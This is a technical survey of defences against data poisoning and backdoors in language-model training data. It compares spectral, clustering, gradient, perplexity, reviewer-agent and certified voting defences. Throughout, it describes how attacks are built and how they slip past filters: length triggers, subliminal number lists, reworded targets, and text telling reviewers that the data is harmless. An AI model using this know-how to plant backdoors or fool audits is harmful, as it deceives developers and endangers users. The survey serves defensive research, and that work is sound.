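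Detection worked in the image tests partly because the pictures had labels. The 250 poisoned pictures were about 0.5% of the whole training set but 5% of the class searched. Web text has no such labels, but a developer could sort a corpus of 260 million documents into 10,000 topics of about 26,000 each. If all 250 poisoned documents were on one topic, they would make up about 1% of that topic. An attacker could avoid this concentration by spreading the documents over many topics.

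In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested the method on models of program code. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data with three kinds of trigger. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, even at 1% poisoning. Since a real defender would not know the poisoning rate, they did not estimate it and always deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 15% of examples. They also varied the model that supplied the vectors and the number of directions used in the score, running 252 combinations in all.

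In two-thirds of the cases, the best settings differed from the usual ones and lowered the attack success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. With a trigger made of randomly varied dead code at a 5% poisoning rate, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best ones cut it to about 4%. No single setting was best everywhere, and the better choices differed between low and high poisoning rates. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success to pick the right setting, so a defender can't count on these best-case figures.

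Le and colleagues also found that recall was only weakly related to the attack success rate after retraining. This fits the recall formula, which implies that the same level of recall can be enough to stop one attack but have no effect on another.

When poison is rare, deleting a fixed share of the corpus works better than deleting in proportion to the true poisoning rate. If one document in a million is poisoned, deleting 1.5 times the poisoned share would remove only 375 of 260 million documents, so nearly all the poison would have to rank in the top 375. A developer who can spare 1% of the corpus can delete 2.6 million documents, and even a fairly poor ranking may place the poison among them.

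### Clustering

Clustering methods look for a group of examples that lie close together and apart from the rest. Activation clustering groups the representations in a trained network, typically into two clusters per label, and treats a suspiciously small cluster as poison. The reliance on a rate is easy to derive for the common rule that chooses two clusters so as to minimise the squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. Suppose $n$ clean points follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ in their widest direction, and a tight group of $N$ poisoned points lies at a distance $\Delta$. Giving the poison its own cluster saves about $N\Delta^2$ of squared distance. Cutting the clean points in half saves about $0.64\,n\sigma^2$. The poison gets its own cluster only if the first saving is larger, which requires

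$$\Delta^2 > \frac{0.64\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{N}{n}$$

When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the method can separate them if they lie $3.6\,\sigma$ from the clean data. If only one in a million is poisoned, the distance must be about $800\,\sigma$. Otherwise the method will divide the clean data and may report half of it as suspicious. The required distance grows with the inverse square root of the poisoned share, as it does for spectral signatures, because both methods depend on how much the poison adds to the total variation.

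Other clustering rules look for dense groups of any size, so 250 similar documents could in principle form a cluster. But a web corpus also contains a great many harmless clusters of that size, and the developer would still have to decide which was the attack. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with 10% of the examples poisoned, CUBE, a filter that uses this kind of clustering, caught at least 98% of the poison. Even with poison this common, its scores imply that it also flagged between 9% and 48% of the clean examples.

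### Gradients

An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters, so it reflects what the model would learn from the example as well as the example's wording. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraCeFul, a method for filtering fine-tuning data. It computes each example's gradient in the output layer, where the model turns its internal vectors into scores for the next token. This gradient is a large grid of numbers, and a mathematical transform separates its broad patterns from its fine detail. GraCeFul keeps the broadest 1/64, compresses it to 32 numbers per example, divides all the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. Unlike spectral signatures, it does not require training on the suspect data first.

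In the team's pilot tests, with 10% poison in a set of trivia questions, the clean and poisoned gradients separated clearly. Deleting the smaller cluster assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the data, which is reasonable for web text, and that the deepest division in the data is between clean and poisoned examples. In a varied corpus with 250 poisoned documents, the deepest division is more likely to be between prose and program code, or between two languages. GraCeFul would then delete the smaller of those groups. It always deletes some data, even when none is poisoned.

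GradSentry avoids this problem by scoring each gradient by itself. It treats part of the output-layer gradient as a matrix and computes the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in its main directions. After dividing each value by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$, it calculates

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score $H$ is close to 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The idea is that a poisoned example teaches both the normal task and the backdoor, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The program sets the cutoff at the dip between a peak of low scores and a peak of high ones. If the poison is too rare to make a peak, the program uses a fixed cutoff of 0.7, so the method can run without assuming a poisoning rate.

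Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger. At the default poisoning rate of 10%, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It also caught all the poison at each rate they tried from 1% to 90%. On WebQA, 1% would be only about 34 examples, so the method does not seem to need many poisoned examples. GraCeFul and CUBE did noticeably worse below 5% and failed above 50%, where poisoned examples were no longer the minority.

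GradSentry's false-positive rate works out at about 9% on WebQA and below 1% on the other three sets. The team reports accuracy mainly as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. F1 depends heavily on the poisoning rate. On one of the sets, GradSentry's F1 was 99.8% at a poisoning rate of 10%, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.044%. With the same error rates on 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 116,000 clean documents and its F1 would be 0.4%. It would still be an excellent filter for a developer who deletes the flagged documents.

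Those error rates may not carry over to web text, because the maximum score depends on the length of the answer. An appendix to the paper gives the output-layer gradient as a sum with one term for each token of the answer. The gradient for an answer of $T$ tokens therefore has at most $T$ non-zero singular values, and for $T$ up to 16 the answer's score cannot exceed $\ln T / \ln 16$. A three-token answer can score at most 0.40, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to exceed the fixed cutoff of 0.7. In all the main tests, the attacker's output was the normal answer followed by the same extra phrase with a link, so every poisoned answer was longer than its clean version and the filter may partly have measured length. An attack with a one-word target answer could score below the fixed cutoff, while clean web documents of a thousand tokens might well score above it.

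Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, computed compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors by backpropagating through only the last four blocks of the model. At that speed, 260 million examples of similar length would take the same processors about 12 days. The method ranks training examples by how closely their gradients match those of known unsafe answers, so it would not find a backdoor whose behaviour the developer had not thought of.

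### Perplexity and loss

Perplexity filters are the simplest detectors in this group. They score each document separately, so a poisoned document is no harder to score when there are 250 of them than when there are 260,000. The poisoning rate matters only if the developer uses it to choose the cutoff. A filter for high perplexity would probably have caught most of the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment.

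Loss trimming is similar, but the score is the loss of the model being trained, which measures how badly the model predicts an example's output. The developer drops the examples with the highest loss. Wan and colleagues used this kind of filter in their work on instruction tuning. The developer usually drops a fixed share of the data, which again requires guessing how much of it is poisoned. The score also changes during training, because poisoned examples no longer have high loss once the model has learned the backdoor.

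Both filters rely on poison being harder to predict than clean text. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. In their attack, BenchDoor, the attacker offers training data that raises a model's score on a popular test and also plants a backdoor. The triggers included a particular way of formatting answer options, tweets about AI, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects such as preventing self-harm. The attack poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples, depending on the task.

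The team measured the perplexity of each input with GPT-2, an older language model, and compared the poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones. They measured loss with a model that had already made two training passes over the poisoned data. They report the loss result as AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so a filter no better than chance scores 0.5.

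| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught by perplexity, at most 5% false positives | AUROC for high loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% | 0.000 |

The poison was easier to predict than clean text on every task. An AUROC of 0.000 means that almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. This makes sense because the attacker's output was always the same, such as a negative label or a refusal, and the model had already learned to give it. A developer who used the standard rule would have deleted clean data and kept almost all the poison.

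If the filter flagged low loss instead, the same scores would have an AUROC of 0.971 on the first task and 1.000 on the others. Wu and colleagues say that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but they ran each configuration only once and did not test a reversed filter as a defence. A corpus with one poisoned document in a million is also a much harder test. Even with an AUROC that rounds to 1.000, an average of 0.05% of the clean documents can rank as more suspicious than a poisoned one, which is 130,000 out of 260 million. The most predictable pages on the web include licence texts, cookie notices and other boilerplate, so a low-loss filter would probably rank many clean pages near the top too.

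A developer could flag both extremes, since the gibberish attack lies at one end and BenchDoor at the other. That would miss poison with ordinary perplexity and poison whose loss the model had not yet learned to reduce.

A related defence called ONION applies perplexity to the prompts that users send to a finished model, deleting words that make a prompt more surprising. It does not depend on the poisoning rate of the training data. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it did well against some inserted triggers on WebQA, in one case cutting attack success from 85% to 6%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, attack success stayed at 93% or more on all four data sets, because no individual word was out of place. ONION also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

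### Patterns that poisoned examples share

TraceGuard starts from a more promising idea for attacks that use a small fixed number of poisoned examples. A few hundred examples can change a large model only if they push it in the same direction, so they must share a feature, such as a repeated phrase or a consistent mismatch between image and caption. Adding clean data doesn't remove that shared feature.

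TraceGuard uses ready-made models to turn every image and caption into vectors. For each pair, it finds the images most similar to the pair's image and checks whether their captions are also similar, then does the same starting from the caption. It also counts how often a phrase recurs in the corpus and tests whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. It makes five rankings from six such features and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. It then uses shared phrases, or a sharp drop in the scores, to decide which pairs belong together and how many to delete, without being given a poisoning rate.

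Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, while the best of three rival filters removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. The measure of attack success was 1% or lower for 13 of the 19 attacks after training on the remaining data.

Li and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate for four of the attacks. With the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard caught all the poison at a rate of 20%. At all four non-zero rates they tried below 5%, it caught none, although it deleted 10% of each corpus. Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain this failure, because in the main test TraceGuard had caught every BadCLIP++ example at a rate of about 0.3%, judging by the published percentages.

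One possible explanation is that TraceGuard needs a minimum number of poisoned examples rather than a minimum share, since a pattern that occurs only a few dozen times is hard to distinguish from coincidence. The percentages in the main test fit 300 poisoned pairs among 100,000. If the team drew from the same 300 pairs when it varied the rate, a 20% rate would require a corpus of at most 1,500 pairs. In a corpus that size, rates below 5% would mean fewer than 75 poisoned pairs. A minimum number for detection would do no harm if it were below the number the attack needs, but nobody has measured the two side by side.

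Recall changed abruptly in further tests. When the team replaced the model that computes the vectors with a closely related one, recall on BadCLIP++ dropped from 100% to 1%. When they mixed 600 poisoned pairs, split equally among four attacks, into a corpus of 100,000, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the pairs from each of three attacks but almost none from BadCLIP++. An attacker who knows the method can also adapt to it. For one attack, using two alternative wordings for the target lowered recall from 100% to 13% and raised the attack success rate after filtering from about 2% to 16%. Alternative wordings did not help two other attacks evade TraceGuard, and altering the images to hide the mismatch largely stopped those attacks from working.

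The filter also deletes data from collections that contain no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of three such collections, and 20% of a mixture from four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from one source and 6% from another, so filtering could noticeably change the balance of a developer's data.

TraceGuard needs two descriptions of the same thing to compare, and a plain web page has only one. A version for fine-tuning data could perhaps compare questions with answers, but Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard only on datasets with images, the largest of which had about 590,000 pairs.

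### A test on crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tried general text-anomaly detectors on a small amount of poison in realistic fine-tuning data. In their scenario, a company collects mathematics questions and answers from the public. One contributor adds examples in which somebody asks for a question on a topic and the answer supplies one. Each example looks harmless, but together they teach the model to repeat questions that other contributors submitted. With 50 such examples, an attacker could recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from one 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%. The effect was similar across fine-tuning sets of different sizes with the same amount of poison, which is further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

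The filtering test used 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. It compared a language model reviewer with three detectors, each run on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. The three detectors flagged the most unusual 2% of the examples, matching the true poisoning rate, which a real developer would not know. Even so, five of the ten settings caught no poisoned examples. The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns what typical text looks like and flags departures from it. Applied to the answers alone, it had a recall of 38.8%, a precision of 36.9% and an F1 of 0.378.

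A recall of 38.8% leaves about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples. Since 50 were enough for the attack to work on that model, the filter would have needed a recall of at least more than 50% to prevent it. Most of the poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics questions, so detectors of odd text unsurprisingly had little to detect.

The 2% cutoff may make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. It allowed about as many flags as there were poisoned examples, so each false positive left one fewer flag for a poisoned example. A developer willing to lose 10% of the benign data could flag about 500 examples and would probably catch more of the poisoned ones. The size of the improvement depends on where the missed examples ranked, which cannot be determined from the published scores.

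## Poisoned examples that read like ordinary text

Detectors that look for odd text did poorly on Furukawa and Oprea's crowdsourced data because most of the poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics questions. A language model can read for meaning, so it may notice a false claim or a wrong answer in fluent prose, but some poisoned examples contain no errors or harmful content.

Clarke and colleagues trained two small models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird. The answers were genuine names from an American bird book of 1838 that have since fallen out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". On their own, these examples had little effect. The team then added 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use. When Michael asked general questions, the models now answered like somebody from the nineteenth century 72% and 77% of the time,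 up from at most 10%. (The language model that scored the replies was rather lenient, by the team's own account.)

A reviewer who reads any one of these examples sees a question about birds and a reasonable answer. Even training a trial model on the suspicious batch alone would have revealed little.

### Reading one example at a time, or many together

In the simplest kind of review, a program sends each training example to a language model and asks whether the example could teach a harmful or deceptive behaviour. The model answers yes or no, or gives a score, and the developer deletes the examples it flags. As with a perplexity filter, a larger corpus doesn't make a poisoned page harder to catch, but it does produce more false alarms.

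A reviewer can also read many examples together and describe what they have in common. This could reveal that the old bird names always go to Michael. But reading a random sample works badly when poison is rare. If 90 of the 100,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 23% chance of containing at least two, the minimum needed to show a pattern.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 that decides whether a customer who uploads data to a company's fine-tuning service is attempting an attack. The agent can view examples one by one or request a summary of the whole data set. It can also question the model before and after training, run a test of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The team ran 20 audits on each of eight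 attacks and five harmless jobs. Basic content moderation of the data caught none of the attacks.

The agent detected 23.1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate when it had only the training data, and 56.2% when it had all its tools. These figures are fragile because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. If the company tolerates no false alarms, detection with all tools drops to 6.2%. Combining audits looks more promising than adding tools. A second agent, which read the reports of ten audits and could investigate further, detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the data and the two models.

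One of the eight attacks was hidden in 1% of an otherwise harmless data set. The audits lasted around 20 turns, and 20 random examples from such a set have only an 18% chance of including a poisoned one. The agent found this attack when it could request a summary of the data. Other copies of a model summarise every chunk, and another model then summarises those summaries. Every example is read, but the summaries can still omit a rare one. If 90 examples in 100,000 are poisoned and each chunk holds 100, most chunks contain none and the rest usually contain one. A model would have to mention that one example in its summary of the chunk, and the final summary would have to keep it. Egler and colleagues did not test an attack that sparse.

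The agent had the most trouble with lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. When it flagged them, it was often because the requests were worded like an attempt to get around safety rules. The numbers themselves showed no sign of a problem. An attacker could also manipulate reviewers by adding text to the training data telling them that everything is harmless. The team's attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

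### The cost of reading a whole corpus

Running a language model over text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. If a reviewer with $N_r$ parameters reads every token once, and a model with $N_t$ parameters trains on every token once, the review costs this fraction of the training compute:

$$\frac{2N_r}{6N_t} = \frac{N_r}{3N_t}$$

For a reviewer with 8 billion parameters, that is 38% of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.7% of the compute needed to train a 400-billion-parameter model. The formula leaves out the reviewer's written answers and practical overheads, which can multiply the compute several times. Even so, a developer of very large models probably has enough compute to have a small language model read its whole cleaned corpus.

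In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) screened for a known topic with less compute. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help somebody make a weapon. First, a simple program searched every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 texts on the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then checked the other 8%.

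The classifier used 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model on 550 billion tokens. Screening took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. At the same speed, screening 20.7 trillion tokens would take those processors about eight weeks, a modest expense for a company training on that much text.

In one version of the screening, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search flagged. The resulting model learned little of the unwanted biology and did as well as before on other subjects. It also resisted later attempts to teach it the material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

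A developer who fears an unknown backdoor has none of these advantages. The trigger might be "velvet anchovy" or any other phrase, so nobody can list keywords for it, and there are no labelled examples to train a classifier on. A poisoned pancake recipe would be among the 92% of documents that the keyword search doesn't flag. Running the classifier on every document would take roughly 10% of training compute, if the documents it skipped are about as long as those it read, and the developer would still have to specify what it should detect.

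It is also hard to tell whether such screening has worked. O'Brien and colleagues could give the finished model a biology test, but a test for a backdoor has to include the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Missed documents matter more with poisoning, because a few hundred poisoned pages could be the entire attack, whereas a model would probably learn little from the same number of virology papers.

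### Filters that know the attack

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, measured how much knowing the attack helps a defender. Their poisoned data consisted of short answers to everyday requests, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Models trained on these answers came to favour a target that the answers did not openly mention. The study used four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four models, including GPT-4.1. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data did so less than 1% of the time.

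The main tests compared six defences. One, a control, deleted a random 10% of the examples. Two looked for words unusually frequent compared with a reference data set, and two used the language model GPT-5.1-mini as a reviewer. The sixth used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer.

The word count and the review each had a basic version, for a defender who doesn't know the attack, and an informed version, for one who does. In the basic review, the language model read up to 1,000 random examples and described any suspicious themes, then checked every example against that description. In the informed review, it received a full account of the attack, including the target. The informed word count used a clean version of the same data set as its reference, which no real defender would have.

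| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Average attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random deletion | 10% | 56% |
| Word count, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% | 52% |
| Word count, informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | 53% |
| Language model review, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53% |
| Language model review, informed | 1.4% to 5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36% |

The attack's average success was five points higher after random deletion than with no defence, so differences of that size are probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, and even then the models named the target more than a third of the time.

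The reviewer could catch other attacks. The basic version caught every poisoned example in a data set whose trigger was a conspicuous made-up word. Reviewers informed of the attack caught every poisoned example in four more data sets, including two that encoded answers to quiz questions in harmless-looking replies. The team used the larger GPT-5 for those two.

With Phantom Transfer, an accurate description of the attack helped the reviewer catch only the few examples that contained a visible hint. In the pro-UK data, the reviewer removed an expression of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party checklist that included "bin liners". The remaining examples were enough to steer the models.

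False alarms were common too. The basic reviewer flagged 7.8% of the examples in clean data, a larger share than in any of the four poisoned sets. At that rate, it would flag about 20 million documents in a clean corpus of 260 million.

Paraphrasing avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which examples are poisoned, but it works only if the new wording removes whatever the attack needs. Rewriting web pages removed nearly all their random strings but kept most of their false claims. Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples contain neither, and many of the answers are too short to change much. For example, "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte". Draganov and colleagues suspect that the answers carry subtle associations between wording and target that many models learn during pretraining. This would explain why the effect survives both rewording and a change of model, but they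 have not identified the features responsible.

Five further defences, tested on GPT-4.1 Mini, did not do much better. After filtering with four statistical detectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, attack success was still between 30% and 82%. A classifier trained on labelled poisoned examples for the same four targets stopped the attack for Stalin, but success for the other three remained between 34% and 56%.

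However, every training example in the main tests was poisoned. When poisoned examples were mixed with clean ones, the attack's success depended on the share of poison rather than the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. A developer with enough trusted data can therefore dilute this attack. On this evidence, the danger comes from a supplier who provides a large part of a fine-tuning set, and there is no sign that a few hundred web pages would be enough. Capping each supplier's share should help against this attack, although it does nothing against 250 poisoned documents in a huge corpus.

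### What auditing the trained models found

If the data looks clean, a developer can still examine the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models with a hidden bias in favor of Reagan. The first used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third scores the conversation. With its standard instructions, Petri gave the poisoned models scores between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention and an unpoisoned model 6.4, so the scores did little to distinguish them.

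Simple questions worked better. The team asked each model about its favourite thing and its loyalties, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the unpoisoned one. It identified the problem as a steered opinion less often, in 0% to 60% of evaluations depending on the model. In the third kind of audit, the team wrote the start of a reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it, with mixed results.

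The audits did worse on a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned. Direct questions raised suspicion in between 0% and 80% of evaluations, compared with 10% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3, and GPT-5 never identified a backdoor from the answers. This is unsurprising, because none of the questions mentioned Reagan. The comparisons included no unpoisoned versions of the other three models, so their rates are harder to interpret.

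### Responses that never appear in the corpus

Searching the whole corpus for one particular output, such as a malicious web address, takes little compute and would find a single copy among billions of documents, but it would miss a response that the model learns without seeing it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn to answer a secret prompt with a specific response when neither appears in its training data. They wanted to help owners of data sets prove that somebody had trained on their text without permission, so the response was a harmless random sequence of tokens.

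The team pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of them poisoned. They checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's 20 most likely continuations of the secret prompt. For the largest model, the probability of matching so many tokens by chance was about $10^{-55}$. This test is easier to pass than one that requires the model to write out the secret response, although the team also shows an example in which the model did so.

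In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, about 150,000 of the 5 billion training tokens (0.003%) were poisoned, roughly a third of the poisoned text in the 250-document experiment. The researchers did not vary the amount of clean data separately, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data matters.

Searching for the response would not have found the poisoned texts, but ordinary cleaning probably would have removed them. They were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make such texts harder to spot. Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer in German using lists of numbers that contained no German, and these lists already look less suspicious.

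### Triggers that are not words

The trigger can also be the length of the input, for example at least 90 tokens, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor*. As few as 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to implant the backdoor. The inputs were ordinary text with no odd words or hidden characters, so searching for a list of suspicious phrases would not find them.

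A user can set off this kind of backdoor by accident. In one test, a model was supposed to email the conversation history to an attacker once the conversation grew long. It produced a correct email command in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials at 700 tokens or more.

Wen and colleagues tested three defences, all of which examine the finished model or its inputs rather than the training data.

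- ONION, which deletes surprising words from a user's prompt, lowered attack success from 100% to 90.5% at its strictest setting. It had cut the average prompt from 100 tokens to 90, so some prompts became too short to activate the backdoor.
- BAIT searches a model for an output that it is unusually ready to produce. It did not detect any of the backdoored models.
- STRIP mixes a prompt with unrelated text and checks whether the answers vary as much as they should. The added text made the prompts about 60 tokens longer. Prompts of 65 to 70 tokens then crossed the threshold and the answers became suspiciously uniform, but prompts of 25 to 34 tokens gave almost no signal.

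The partial successes of ONION and STRIP were accidental and depended on length. Wen and colleagues suggest testing for length directly, by sending the model similar prompts of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. But a developer would have to think of every such property in advance to test for it.

Reviewing the training data might work better against this attack than the tested defences, although the team did not try it. The trigger is invisible, but a reviewer can still see the bad answers. In the classification version, the poisoned examples pair ordinary text with a wrong label, and in another version the answer openly discloses the model's confidential instructions. A reviewer who checks whether each answer is correct and appropriate could catch both without knowing that length is the trigger.

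### Rarity or disguise

Some of these failures happen because poisoned examples are rare. If half the data were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 examples would contain about 500 poisoned ones, and false alarms would no longer far outnumber real detections. A developer can reduce these failures by reading all the data instead of a sample, or by reviewing each supplier's data separately, so that one supplier's poisoned examples make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees.

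The other failures occur because the poison is disguised, and adding more of it would not make it easier to detect. In Phantom Transfer, the clearest case, every example was poisoned, yet an informed reviewer flagged fewer than 6% of them. Searching for a response that is absent from the corpus fails at any poisoning rate, and so does checking for suspicious words when the trigger is length. More review of the same kind would not solve these problems, so the developer needs other evidence, such as who supplied the data or how the trained model behaves.

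Poisoned examples can be both few and well disguised. Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the data, and the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment were full of gibberish, but the number lists of Clarke and colleagues have neither limitation. About 500 of them among 100,000 clean ones were enough to backdoor a small model. A sample of the data would contain few of them, and a reviewer who read all 500 would see only numbers. However, this form of the effect seems to require the attacker to start from the same model as the victim.

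## Training methods that guarantee resistance to a stated number of examples

Filtering removes only the poison it detects. Some training methods instead limit how much any small group of examples can affect the finished model, even if nobody finds the group. They come with proofs that hold for a stated number of examples, which suits a developer facing an attacker who has a few hundred pages, whatever the size of the corpus. These methods also make the model less capable, and the loss is severe in pretraining.

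### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a simple method of this kind in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The developer divides the training data into $S$ separate parts and trains one model on each. Every model answers each question, and the developer uses the most common answer. An example in one part has no effect on models trained on the other parts, so an attacker who plants one example can change at most one model's answer to each question.

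The guarantee holds only if a planted example cannot affect the other parts of the training data. A hash of each example's content therefore decides which part the example goes into. If the developer assigned examples to parts in order instead, one insertion would push every later example into a different part. The training program also sorts the examples within each part and uses fixed random seeds, so the same part always produces the same model. Cleaning steps that compare examples need similar care. If a planted page causes a duplicate filter to delete a clean page, the attacker makes two changes with one page.

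Suppose a developer splits the data into 11 parts, trains a model on each, and asks every model for the capital of Peru. Eight answer "Lima", two answer "Cusco" and one gives an irrelevant answer. The attacker's most efficient move is to switch a vote from Lima to Cusco, which cuts Lima's lead by two.

| Parts spoiled | Lima | Cusco | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
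| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

"Lima" is certain to survive any two changes but might not survive three. More generally, $k$ changes reduce the lead by at most $2k$. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the top two answers, the vote certifies the output against $k$ changes when

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

The proof assumes that a single planted example can take over its whole part, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the attacker disguised the example or how often training repeats it within that part. Nor does it depend on the size of the data set. Adding or deleting an example counts as one change, while altering one counts as two because the altered version may land in a different part.

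Even if all $S$ models vote the same way, the certificate covers at most $(S-1)/2$ changes, so protection against 250 planted documents takes at least 501 parts. The models also have to agree, which depends on how well each can learn from its small share of the data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they certified at least half against nine such changes.

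*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which splits the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to $d$ models, and trains $d$ times as many models in total. A poisoned example still reaches only one model in $S$, but some of those models probably voted against the winner already, so the attacker gains less by corrupting them. On three image data sets, this raised the share of certified test images by at most 3 to 5 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean data.

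### Triggers, and protection beyond the proof

A certificate applies to a single input. Suppose a user's question ends with "velvet anchovy", and the answer "Lima" wins by enough votes to certify it against 250 changes to the training data. If the data contains 250 poisoned pages, deleting them would be 250 changes, so models trained on the clean data would also have answered "Lima". The developer can conclude this without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the data.

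The developer has to compute the certificate on the question that contains the trigger, because good certificates on ordinary test questions don't apply to the triggered one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add that the trigger must not mislead models trained on clean data, since a vote cannot protect against an input that confuses every model even without poisoning.

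Splitting the data can also help against attacks too large for the certificate. Wang and Feizi put a black square on some of 1.28 million training images and gave those images a false label. They compared a single model with a vote among 16 models, which can certify resistance to at most seven changes.

| Poisoned images | Average per part | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
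| 32 | 2 | 70% | 23% |
| 64 | 4 | 85% | 57% |
| 128 | 8 | 95% | 84% |
| 384 | 24 | 98% | 97% |

With a one-pixel trigger, which is harder to learn, an attack using 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 67% of the time against the single model and 0.35% of the time against the vote.

Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples each model sees but leaves their percentage about the same. As Wang and Feizi point out, the vote therefore helps beyond its certificate only if an attack gets weaker when the data shrinks and the percentage stays the same. The experiments on language models found this pattern. Attacks needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, so splitting should be more effective, even though diluting the poison with clean data is useless.

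Suppose a developer splits a pretraining corpus into ten parts and trains a model on each, and an attacker has planted 250 documents. Each part gets about 25, well below the 100 that failed in every model Souly and colleagues pretrained. To backdoor six of the ten models, an attacker would need more than 600 documents if they could choose where each one went, and roughly 1,000 if they couldn't. Choosing is hard with the hash that Wang and Feizi use, because its weights are random. These numbers are an extrapolation from experiments that did not involve splitting, and the formal certificate for ten parts covers only four changes.

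Splitting the training data into even a few parts can substantially reduce accuracy. In the image tests, the single model was right 52.5% of the time, a vote of three models 35.9%, and a vote of 16 models 18.3%. The task had 1,000 categories, and the loss was much smaller when the correct answer only had to be among the top 100. To get a rough limit on the number of parts, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the data set by the amount of data one model needs for acceptable accuracy.

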